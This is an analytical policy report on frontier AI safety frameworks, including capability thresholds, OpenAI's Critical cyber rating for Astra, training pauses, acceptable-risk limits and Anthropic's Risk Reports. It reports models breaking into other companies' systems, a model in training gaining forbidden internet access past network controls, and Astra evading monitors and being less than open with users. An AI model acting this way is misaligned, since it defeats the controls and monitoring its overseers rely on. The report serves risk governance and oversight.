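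The threshold was less help in deciding what those controls should be. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Version 2 lists security practices and sample safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. Six months later it had a model that might be Critical, and it still had not published an update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dates from 2023. OpenAI had defined the Critical level early, but it was still working out how to handle a Critical model when it might already have had one, which preset limits are supposed to prevent.

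The decision that the safeguards were good enough had a similar gap. Under the framework, OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. In September it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, and filters outside the model catch some of the requests it doesn't refuse. But OpenAI's September posts about the release don't give the score Astra needed, so a reader can't tell whether it passed or by how much.

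### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's two-week pause in training is harder to credit to the threshold. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

OpenAI cited both Astra's results and the Hugging Face attack when it explained the slowdown on 18 August. Two weeks later it described the pause as a response to the attack. The attack probably mattered more, because OpenAI began to restrict its models' access to code and the internet immediately after it, before Astra's results were in. OpenAI also held back its largest training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

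Astra had no part in the attack, and OpenAI had never rated any earlier model Critical, so the models that broke into other companies' systems were all officially below the Critical threshold. The threshold was no guide to their behavior because it is based on what a model can do in a test, not what it will do when left to work. OpenAI's monitoring at the time concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover some training and testing with tools. A threshold can make this kind of mistake more likely if staff relax about everything below it.

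The September pause had a different trigger. On the 20th, a model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

OpenAI had a safety case for the training, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe to go ahead. The argument depended on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls. No capability threshold was involved, but the safety case served the same purpose. OpenAI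 had stated in advance what had to be true for training to continue, and it stopped when part of that turned out to be false.

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI decided the fate of GPT-6.1 Astra by judgement. It faulted the model on staying on task and being open with users, and the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either. The framework treats good behaviour as one of several possible safeguards against a dangerous model acting on its own, but sets no pass mark for it. OpenAI may well have had an internal pass mark, which could have helped its staff decide quickly and consistently, but nobody outside could have held the company to it.

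OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a more regular process. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it reaches the public. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model. As the model gains more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour.

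Each review considers whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. Somebody still has to judge this, but a written process now determines when. The Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the result, which is looser than the framework's requirement that every covered release go through the group.

The safety cases are unfinished too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, calls them an "aspirational north star". For now, the company wants structured safety documents before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning continues.

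### Time and cost

OpenAI acted within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical. A company that still had to decide whether expert hacking ability was a problem would probably have taken longer. OpenAI then took 25 days to confirm the rating. It spent that time testing the model and building protections, which a developer has to do even with a preset threshold.

OpenAI said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In November it acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases. Forlini reported that, according to experts who spoke to Fortune, the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that expense resulted from an accident rather than a threshold.

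These figures don't measure how long people spent deciding, or how long they would have spent without a threshold, so they neither confirm nor refute the Forum's claim about efficiency. A fair test would compare how long the same company takes to go from test result to decision with and without a preset limit. GPT-6.1 Astra might serve as the comparison, but only if OpenAI disclosed when its staff first saw the bad results.

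There is a little more evidence on the smaller decision of whether to stop a single training run. In August OpenAI introduced a rule that staff must pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a security alert of the most serious kind was false. On 20 September a run that should have stopped automatically did not, which caused confusion about whether it needed to stop. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered that alert, staff overran it by about two hours.

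IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September, this system would have helped only after someone had given the order.

### Results close to the line

Preset limits save the least time when a result falls close to the limit. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh warned about this in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), arguing that Anthropic's open-ended definitions of its safety levels could introduce uncertainty into decisions about catastrophic risk.

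OpenAI's definitions also leave room for dispute. One of its two tests for Critical requires working attacks on "many" well-defended real systems. The expert trials that OpenAI described in September covered one browser and one operating system. A sceptic inside the company could have argued that two systems are not "many" and asked for another month of trials. The framework lets the advisory group request deeper research and sets no deadline for it.

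Companies have mostly dealt with doubtful results by assuming the worst, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a short Bloomberg item, reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity. This is sensible when the safeguards already exist, because a needless precaution is then a fairly small burden. But if every new model counts as High, people can no longer use the rating to tell which models are more dangerous. Assuming the worst can also be very expensive at the Critical level, where the framework requires a halt.

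An early-warning level deals with part of the problem. The company sets it below the real threshold, and crossing it obliges staff to start building safeguards and to test more often. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, included early-warning tests meant to flag any model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. A safety margin allows for the possibility that tests understate what a model can do. The company lowers the threshold by the largest error it thinks likely.

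Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test of hacking skill. Scores are rising by 5 points a month, the company tests every month, and the safeguards take three months to build. A model could therefore gain 20 points between the last test it passes and the day the safeguards are ready. If the tests may also understate its ability by 10 points, the early-warning level should be:

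80 − 5 × (1 + 3) − 10 = 50

If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the warning level drops to 30. When progress is fast enough, the level falls so low that almost every new model crosses it, and the company again treats them all as dangerous. Building safeguards faster, or building them before any model needs them, keeps the level useful for longer.

OpenAI's High level worked as an early warning for Critical. In cybersecurity, it gave the company six months' notice, from February, when OpenAI first treated a model as High, to August, when it had Astra's results. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards with each release over that time, but a warning level helps much more if the company has already written down what it will need at the next level.

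### The incentive not to declare a crossing

The more a company must do once a model crosses a threshold, the more it gains by staying under it. Declaring a model Critical can stop its development, delay a product and take computing power away from other work. A capability threshold therefore gives a company an incentive to produce low test scores, just as a risk threshold gives it an incentive to produce low risk estimates. This can happen without anyone lying. A team can test a model with poor tools, give it too little time, or interpret a borderline result generously, and each choice may look reasonable on its own.

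OpenAI guards against some of this by testing a version that rarely refuses and by treating the score as a lower bound. METR found that companies' policies commonly include a testing schedule and a promise to draw out a model's full abilities.

The timing of tests also matters. OpenAI's framework mainly requires tests before a model goes into use. OpenAI tests a model still in training only if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. Yet the Critical level is supposed to apply during development as well as at release. A developer that tests late might find that a model crossed the threshold weeks earlier, while staff were working on it under weaker controls.

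The people who make the decision are not independent either. OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the company's revenue, decides whether to reappoint members of the Safety Advisory Group. The group has instructions to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is a reasonable way to run a business, but it gives people who are unsure about a result one more reason to choose the less serious interpretation.

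Anthropic and OpenAI, however, both acted on doubtful results and accepted the consequences, and OpenAI later confirmed the more serious rating. This is evidence that companies don't always follow the incentive. But the incentive may have been weaker than usual in these cases. Anthropic had its protections ready, and OpenAI had just suffered a public security failure that would have made an optimistic rating hard to defend. A Critical rating is also publicity for a model's capabilities. And if a company missed a crossing or talked itself out of one, there would be no announcement to study, so the known cases can't show how often that happens.

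Anthropic's old rule for doubtful cases is probably the best of the available remedies. When a company must show that a model is below the threshold, weak testing no longer helps it, because a poor test can't rule out a crossing. The rule still depends on who judges the evidence. Kasirzadeh called for ways to hold developers accountable when they wrongly place a model below a threshold. A board could start by giving the people who rate models fixed terms that the chief executive can't cut short or decline to renew. Outside testers can help too, if the company gives them enough access.

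A company can also make it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, which gives staff less reason to distort the result but gives leadership more room to explain a bad one away. One compromise is to fix a series of escalating responses in advance, beginning with closer monitoring and stricter security and ending with a full halt. OpenAI's response in August looked much like the early steps of such a series. Declaring that Astra might be Critical was easier because OpenAI did not stop all work on the model, although the framework calls for a halt.

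## How are benefits weighed against risks when no acceptable level is stated?

The Frontier Model Forum also claims that companies without thresholds will find it hard to weigh benefits against risks. They have to weigh them because no safeguard is perfect and every release adds some danger. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that its model helps somebody acquire a biological weapon. The company may never have written the figure down or even estimated it, but by releasing the model it has decided that the increase is small enough.

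A company that states no limit still sets one through its release decisions. When OpenAI released Astra, it accepted the risk from whatever got past both the model and the filters around it. An outsider who knew a company's risk estimates could work out roughly where its limit lies. Suppose a company releases models that it thinks add 0.05 and 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, but holds back one that it thinks adds 0.6. Its limit seems to be between 0.3 and 0.6 points, unless it held the last model back for another reason.

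Outsiders rarely have such estimates. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found no company whose framework scored its risk scenarios for likelihood and severity. They add that a stated limit gives people a reference point for seeing when a company relaxes its standards. If the limit is unstated, it can double without anyone noticing, including the staff who apply it.

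Without a stated limit, each release also reopens the question of how much risk is too much, and the people who favour release usually have better evidence. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) credits its Claude models with helping to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. It also reports that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. The commercial benefits are even easier to count. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

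People who argue for delay can usually point only to an event that has not happened and may never happen. Each release without a catastrophe makes their case harder to argue, although it proves little. If every release carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, 50 releases would still pass without one about 90% of the time.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a release is worth $500 million and adds a 0.2% chance of a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $200 million (0.002 × $100 billion), so the release looks justified. But experts could plausibly put the added chance anywhere from 0.05% to 2%. Suppose also that the company had set a limit of 0.1 percentage points on the added chance a year earlier.

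| Added chance of the loss | Expected harm | Benefit minus expected harm | Result of weighing | Result under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $50 million | +$450 million | Release | Release |
| 0.2% | $200 million | +$300 million | Release | Hold back |
| 0.5% | $500 million | Zero | Even | Hold back |
| 2% | $2 billion | −$1.5 billion | Hold back | Hold back |

When the company weighs benefit against harm, its decision changes at a 0.5% chance of disaster, which is well within the range of plausible estimates. Anyone who wants the release can therefore argue for a lower chance of disaster or a higher benefit. If the sales team raises its forecast from $500 million to $2.5 billion, the release passes even at the most pessimistic estimate of the risk, although the model is no safer.

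Under the limit, the company doesn't have to consider the sales forecast, only whether the model adds more than 0.1 percentage points of risk. That is still hard to determine because the plausible estimates fall on both sides of 0.1, so the company also needs a rule for which estimate to use. If it uses the most pessimistic one, it has to remove 95% of the added risk before release.

If 0.2% is the right estimate, however, the limit forbids a release whose benefits exceed its expected harm by $300 million. The limit would also allow a minor update worth $20 million that adds a 0.05% chance of the loss, even though the update's expected harm is $50 million. A company would do better to treat the limit as a ceiling and still weigh benefits against risks for releases that fall below it.

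Judging releases one at a time also obscures their combined risk. Ten releases a year at 0.2% each add up to about a 2% yearly chance of losing $100 billion. The benefits of each release exceed its expected harm, and the same is true of all ten together, with $5 billion of benefits against about $2 billion of expected harm. People outside the company might still refuse to accept a 1 in 50 chance of such a loss every year, and only a limit on the total yearly risk would enforce that refusal.

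The sums also depend on the company counting everybody's losses as its own. Suppose it could lose at most $10 billion before going bankrupt. Its own expected loss is then $20 million at 0.2% and $200 million at 2%, both less than the $500 million that the release is worth. If the company receives most of that benefit, it gains from the release at every estimate in the table, while the public would bear most of the loss.

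### How other industries choose a level

Koessler and colleagues describe three main ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. One is to look at the risks people already take. Some regulators have studied everyday activities such as driving, and American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. This method suits AI poorly where people haven't chosen the risk they face. A driver accepts some danger in return for getting to work, but the victims of an AI-assisted pandemic might never have used the model.

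Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from another industry or country. Many use the same limit for individuals, a 1 in a million chance of death per year, but limits for large accidents vary much more. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept 1 in a million, which is 1,000 times the Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI company that promised to follow "established practice" could therefore choose almost any limit for large accidents.

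The remaining method is to compare costs and benefits systematically, which few regulators have done. Maritime regulators are an exception. They worked out how much benefit to society would outweigh the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, measured benefit by companies' revenues, and applied the result to shipping.

Suppose, using invented figures, that airlines earn $500 billion a year and their accidents kill 500 people. That is $1 billion of revenue per death, so a type of shipping that earns $20 billion would have a target of at most 20 deaths a year. An AI company with $100 billion in revenue would be allowed 100 expected deaths, and if its revenue tripled, it could claim 300. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue can also understate the benefit, because fundamental scientific advances may bring a company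 little income. For example, an open model that doctors use free of charge would give its developer almost no allowance.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries, including the British nuclear industry, use two risk limits instead of one. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and can stop adding safeguards only when the cost of another would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The rule comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and has spread to the nuclear, aerospace and shipping industries.

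Suppose the company in the example sets its upper limit at 0.1 percentage points and its lower limit at 0.01. Basic safeguards have brought the added chance of the $100 billion loss down to 0.05, and the company is considering three more measures, in this order:

| Measure | Cost | Added chance after it | Expected harm avoided | Cost compared with harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter identity checks | $10 million | 0.03 points | $20 million | Half |
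| Human review of suspicious accounts | $30 million | 0.02 points | $10 million | 3 times |
| Moving the whole service to isolated hardware | $1 billion | 0.015 points | $5 million | 200 times |

The company clearly has to introduce the identity checks and can refuse to move the service. The human review would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, since it costs three times what it saves. Under ALARP the company still has to adopt it unless three to one is grossly disproportionate, and people could reasonably disagree about that. Koessler and colleagues report that critics call the rule vague and say it causes excessive caution and stifles innovation.

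The ALARP rule makes it easier to hold a company to account. The company must be able to show which further safeguards it considered and why it rejected them, and an overseer can dispute each reason separately. With a single limit, a company at 0.09 points would have nothing more to explain.

### Three value judgements

Better data would narrow the range of estimates, but a company or regulator would still have to make three choices that data can't settle. The most basic is how much harm a given benefit can justify. Koessler and colleagues ask, for example, whether scientific advances can offset discrimination or disinformation. They also raise the second choice, which is how much weight to give future generations. The third is how much it should matter who is harmed, which a total in dollars ignores. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, have to meet stricter limits near schools,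 hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable.

People also have to decide how much the cost of safeguards should count. A regulator could set a looser limit where safeguards are expensive, or it could use ALARP, where cost never moves the upper limit but affects how much a company has to do below it. In AI, much of the burden is delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. Outsiders can see that Anthropic gave something up, but because its policy sets no acceptable level of risk, they can't tell whether six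 weeks was too little, too much or about right.

The last choice is how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose the added chance of the $100 billion loss is either 0.05% or 2%, and nobody knows which. Releasing the model gains $450 million on average if the low figure is right and loses $1.5 billion if the high one is. A company that counts every dollar equally should release the model only if it thinks the high figure has less than a 23% chance of being right. If it regards a wrongful release as twice as bad per dollar as a wrongful delay, that limit falls to 13%. Two people who agree on the evidence and put the chance at 18% could therefore reach opposite decisions.

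A company that states no limit still makes all three choices whenever it releases a model, but it doesn't have to disclose them or make them the same way next time.

### How twelve companies scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI provide the most detailed evidence on how little companies say about acceptable risk. In December 2025 they published scores for the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish one. They used 65 weighted criteria based on the work of Campos and colleagues, which draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, reduces them, and governs these decisions, with each area counting for a quarter of the total score.

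For each criterion, a company got 0% if its framework did not mention the subject, 50% if it covered the subject in moderate detail but with important gaps, and 100% if its coverage was exemplary. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
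|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |

A company that copied the best published practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most of the room for improvement is in governance, where such a company would score 75%, compared with 39% in risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance from older industries, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

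The scores for stating an acceptable level of risk are among the lowest. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost every other company scored below 10%. Several companies described the outcomes they wanted to prevent, and xAI put numbers on some of them, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. But no company said how likely such an outcome would have to be before it stopped. The study's example of a complete limit is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

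Almost every company also scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. None set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

Independent oversight inside the twelve companies was uneven. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, with 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% for oversight by a board committee, while nine scored 10% or less. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

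The study measures what companies have written down, which can differ greatly from what they do. A company with careful staff but a thin document would score badly, while xAI released Grok 4 without the test results its framework had promised. The scores also don't show how well an arrangement works. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned 90% as an advisory committee, although the company's leadership can overrule it. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

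The scores are this low partly because they compare a young industry with much older ones. But the gap on acceptable risk doesn't depend on the exact scores, because anyone can check the frameworks for a probability. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful for developing risk management inside companies than for holding them to account.

The study's 2026 revision still scores Anthropic on a policy from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and the new version requires the company to explain publicly how it weighs risks against benefits.

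### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy now requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must assess the residual risk from each threat and the overall risk, then explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. The policy does not specify how much risk a given benefit can justify.

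Anthropic may judge that the risk from the whole industry is high but want to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. In that case, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

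The rule matters because almost any release can look acceptable when judged only by its marginal risk. Suppose existing models add 0.15 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and five companies each release a new model that adds 0.05. Every company stays within a marginal limit of 0.1 points, but the total risk rises to 0.4 points. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own share is small, which would at least tell readers about the total.

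According to its contents page, Anthropic's February report starts discussing benefits on page 87. These are the benefits of Anthropic "operating as a frontier AI company", and they include choosing especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical for others, and informing the world about AI. The overall risk assessment shares a section with the comparison with benefits, which is used to decide whether the risk is worth taking. That section and the next both start on page 91, so it takes up less than a page of a report more than 90 pages long.

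A benefit of this kind is very hard to weigh. It comes from the company's position in the industry, so Anthropic could cite it for every model, however dangerous. A reader who thinks Anthropic makes the industry safer may accept a lot of risk, while one who thinks it speeds up a race may count the same position as a harm. Neither can calculate how large the benefit is or how much of it would be lost if Anthropic delayed one release.

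Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives readers more information about risks. It covers the period up to 15 July. It concentrates on catastrophic harms and so leaves out dangers such as mass job losses, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains. To assess misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, the report sets out eight numbered claims and shows which ones its conclusion depends on.

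One claim in the report is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it, though the report's headings describe their individual conclusions as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, they can justify the stronger claim if they are independent. For example, if each argument alone would lower the chance from 50% to 30%, four independent arguments would lower it to about 3%. If all four relied on the same tests, and those tests were flawed in the same way, the chance might stay close to 30%. Readers should therefore check whether the four arguments share weaknesses.

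Readers can also see when a rating changes. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity testing. It released both models with the higher rating. In the worked example, someone could call both a 0.05% chance and a 2% chance "low", though only the smaller chance justifies the release. Anthropic has never said which rating would be too high, so outsiders can't tell how much closer the change brought it to stopping.

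Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had an internal model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release, though it was not slowing development broadly. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, suggests that the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. The decision would be useful evidence of Anthropic's unstated limit on risk only if danger was the reason.

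The August report also disclosed a serious mistake in the information behind the February report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 contractors had held 133 million conversations there. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that the same setting switched off both the filters and the logging, so nothing alerted Anthropic. The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

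Anthropic later had another model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 of them. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests, and a manual review found no clearly malicious use. The harm was probably small. But in February Anthropic had compared the benefits of its models with a risk estimate that did not account for a gap in its safeguards, and no reader could have known this. To its credit, Anthropic published the mistake and said it now thought other unknown problems were more likely.

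Some of the evidence is still missing from the public version. Before publication, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section with access to internal messages and documents. The model judged the section honest and broadly accurate, but objected that one passage was too reassuring and that the public text left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the missing evidence would change their minds. Outside reviewers can see more, and METR (2026) judged that the February report's "very low" rating for the risk from automated research, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff, was not adequately supported.

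### The case against a number

Putting a number on acceptable risk could make some of these problems worse. A model like Claude has so many uses that nobody can list them all, let alone estimate their value. Koessler and colleagues compare this objection to one that people could make about electricity, whose suppliers could not foresee its consequences or be expected to prevent them. A limit set without knowing the benefits might block a model that would have sped up the search for a cancer drug, and nobody would know about the loss.

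This objection is stronger against comparing costs and benefits than against setting a ceiling on risk. A company can decide not to add more than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a pandemic without knowing what a model is worth. It needs some idea of the benefits to choose 0.1 instead of 0.01 or 1, but it has to make that choice only once, and can do so when no particular launch is at stake.

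False precision is a more serious worry. An estimate of 0.08% may be the average of a few experts' guesses about an event with no precedent, but it looks like a measurement in a way that a rating of "low" does not. If the limit is 0.1%, the risk appears to fall within it, and the precise figure gives that result what Koessler and colleagues call an "added veneer of plausibility".

As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest that different experts could each assess one stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single person controls the estimate. This makes deliberate manipulation harder but doesn't remove a shared bias. If an attack has five stages and each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the whole attack has about a 3% chance. If every expert is slightly too optimistic and says 40%, the estimate drops to about 1%, a third of the true figure.

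A company could instead set its limit in broad steps and publish its estimate as a range. It might say that it will not release a model if the added chance of a catastrophe could plausibly exceed 1 in 1,000, and publish the assumption that most affects the upper end of its range. Critics could then challenge a specific claim, and the company would not have to pretend it could tell 0.08% from 0.12%. The 0.05% to 2% range in the worked example would fail this test, so the company would have to improve its safeguards or find better evidence before releasing the model.

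## What do thresholds do for the organisations that deploy AI?

A bank that uses another company's model usually can't find out whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon, because it lacks the experts and can't get the version with weakened refusals that the developer's testers use. But the bank decides who uses the model, which accounts and systems the model can reach, and whether a person approves its actions. The Frontier Model Forum argues that thresholds set in advance help deployers, as well as developers and regulators, deal with hazards before they cause harm.

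Developers' thresholds mostly concern catastrophes, while a bank is more likely to worry about an AI agent that sends $2 million to the wrong account. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone can miss how people use a system after release. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI, says that developers often don't know how customers will use a model, and that deployers may not realise their own use carries risks the developer never considered.

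### What a deployer needs to know

A deployer needs to know which level a model reached, what the developer tested, which safeguards must stay on and where those safeguards are weak. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra gives customers at least some information on each of these.

| What the deployer needs | What OpenAI published about Astra | What a deployer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Level reached | Critical for cybersecurity | Keep the model off networks it doesn't need, or choose a weaker model |
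| Tests | Misuse, hidden instructions, and behaviour in realistic office and browsing tasks | Repeat the relevant tests on its own tasks |
| Safeguards | OpenAI monitors all external work in which Astra uses tools | Ask whether this covers the service it is buying |
| Weaknesses | Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to, and its written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's | Add controls that don't depend on that reasoning, such as payment limits |

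The Critical rating matters even to a bank that has no interest in hacking, because a model that can break out of a hardened browser might also get past weak internal controls. The bank therefore has a reason to restrict the model's access. If the bank only wants to sort invoices, it could decide not to use Astra at all.

The rating also affects what deployers can buy. At first, only a small group of testers had full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to widen access for defensive work later through its Daybreak Blue programme. A hospital security team outside the first group would have had to wait or use another tool.

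The OpenAI overview mainly describes safeguards that the company runs itself. It doesn't list the settings that customers must leave on, so a careful customer would ask for that list and put it in the contract.

European law gives some companies a right to information, but the required minimum leaves out much of what they need. *Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to help companies that build it into their own AI systems understand its capabilities and limitations. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the licence and the origin of the training data. They don't include the capability level, the results of risk tests or the safeguards that must stay on. Developers put test results in a separate file, which regulators can request. A company that buys a finished assistant and builds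 nothing has no such right under Article 53, so it depends on its supplier for information.

US federal agencies can demand more because they are large customers. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies that buy a language model to request its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to give feedback, and a model, system or data card. These cards often include known risks and test scores. Agencies can also ask what a reseller has changed. They should make the requirements a condition of payment so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation.

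However, the memo is meant to keep ideological bias out of models, so an agency could follow it fully without learning whether a model had crossed a cybersecurity threshold. The memo also acknowledges that agencies buying through a reseller depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The Department of Energy (2026) has made the memo mandatory purchasing policy for the whole department. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, set its own AI purchasing rules to take effect on 19 October.

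### A deployer's own limit

A deployer can also set a threshold for its own use. NIST calls this a risk tolerance, meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. In its framework, which is voluntary and under revision, NIST prescribes no level and asks organisations to follow their sector's rules or, where none exist, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

A hypothetical bank lets an AI agent make large payments and will accept at most one wrong payment per 100,000. In a trial, the agent makes 30,000 payments without an error.

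This looks like strong evidence, but an agent that made ten times as many errors as the limit allows would still have about a 5% chance of such a clean record. If the agent gets each payment wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of *n* payments without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

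For 30,000 payments, the bound is 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The agent may well be within the limit, but to show this the bank would need about 300,000 payments without an error, or about 470,000 with a single error.

At 1,000 large payments a day, 300,000 payments take 300 days. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and results from the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The bank could start sooner by having a person approve each payment. If the agent proposed 30,000 payments without an error, and reviewers catch nine out of ten wrong payments, the upper bound on the rate of errors that get through is about 1 in 100,000. The bank would also have to test the reviewers by slipping wrong payments into the queue, because people who almost never see an error tend to stop looking for one.

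The calculation doesn't cover fraud, because it assumes that errors are independent, and a criminal who finds an invoice that fools the agent will send it again. The developer's tests help here. OpenAI reports that Astra is much better than its predecessor at resisting prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads. But neither the overview nor the Critical rating gives an error rate that the bank could use in its calculation. The bank would still be wise to cap what the agent can send to a new recipient.

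### What deployers must answer for now

In the European Union, most deployers' duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect. The AI Act attaches these duties to particular uses, such as hiring, education and credit, regardless of the underlying model's capability level. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises the duties as following the instructions for use, putting competent people in charge, maintaining data quality, monitoring the system, and warning others and suspending use if a risk appears.

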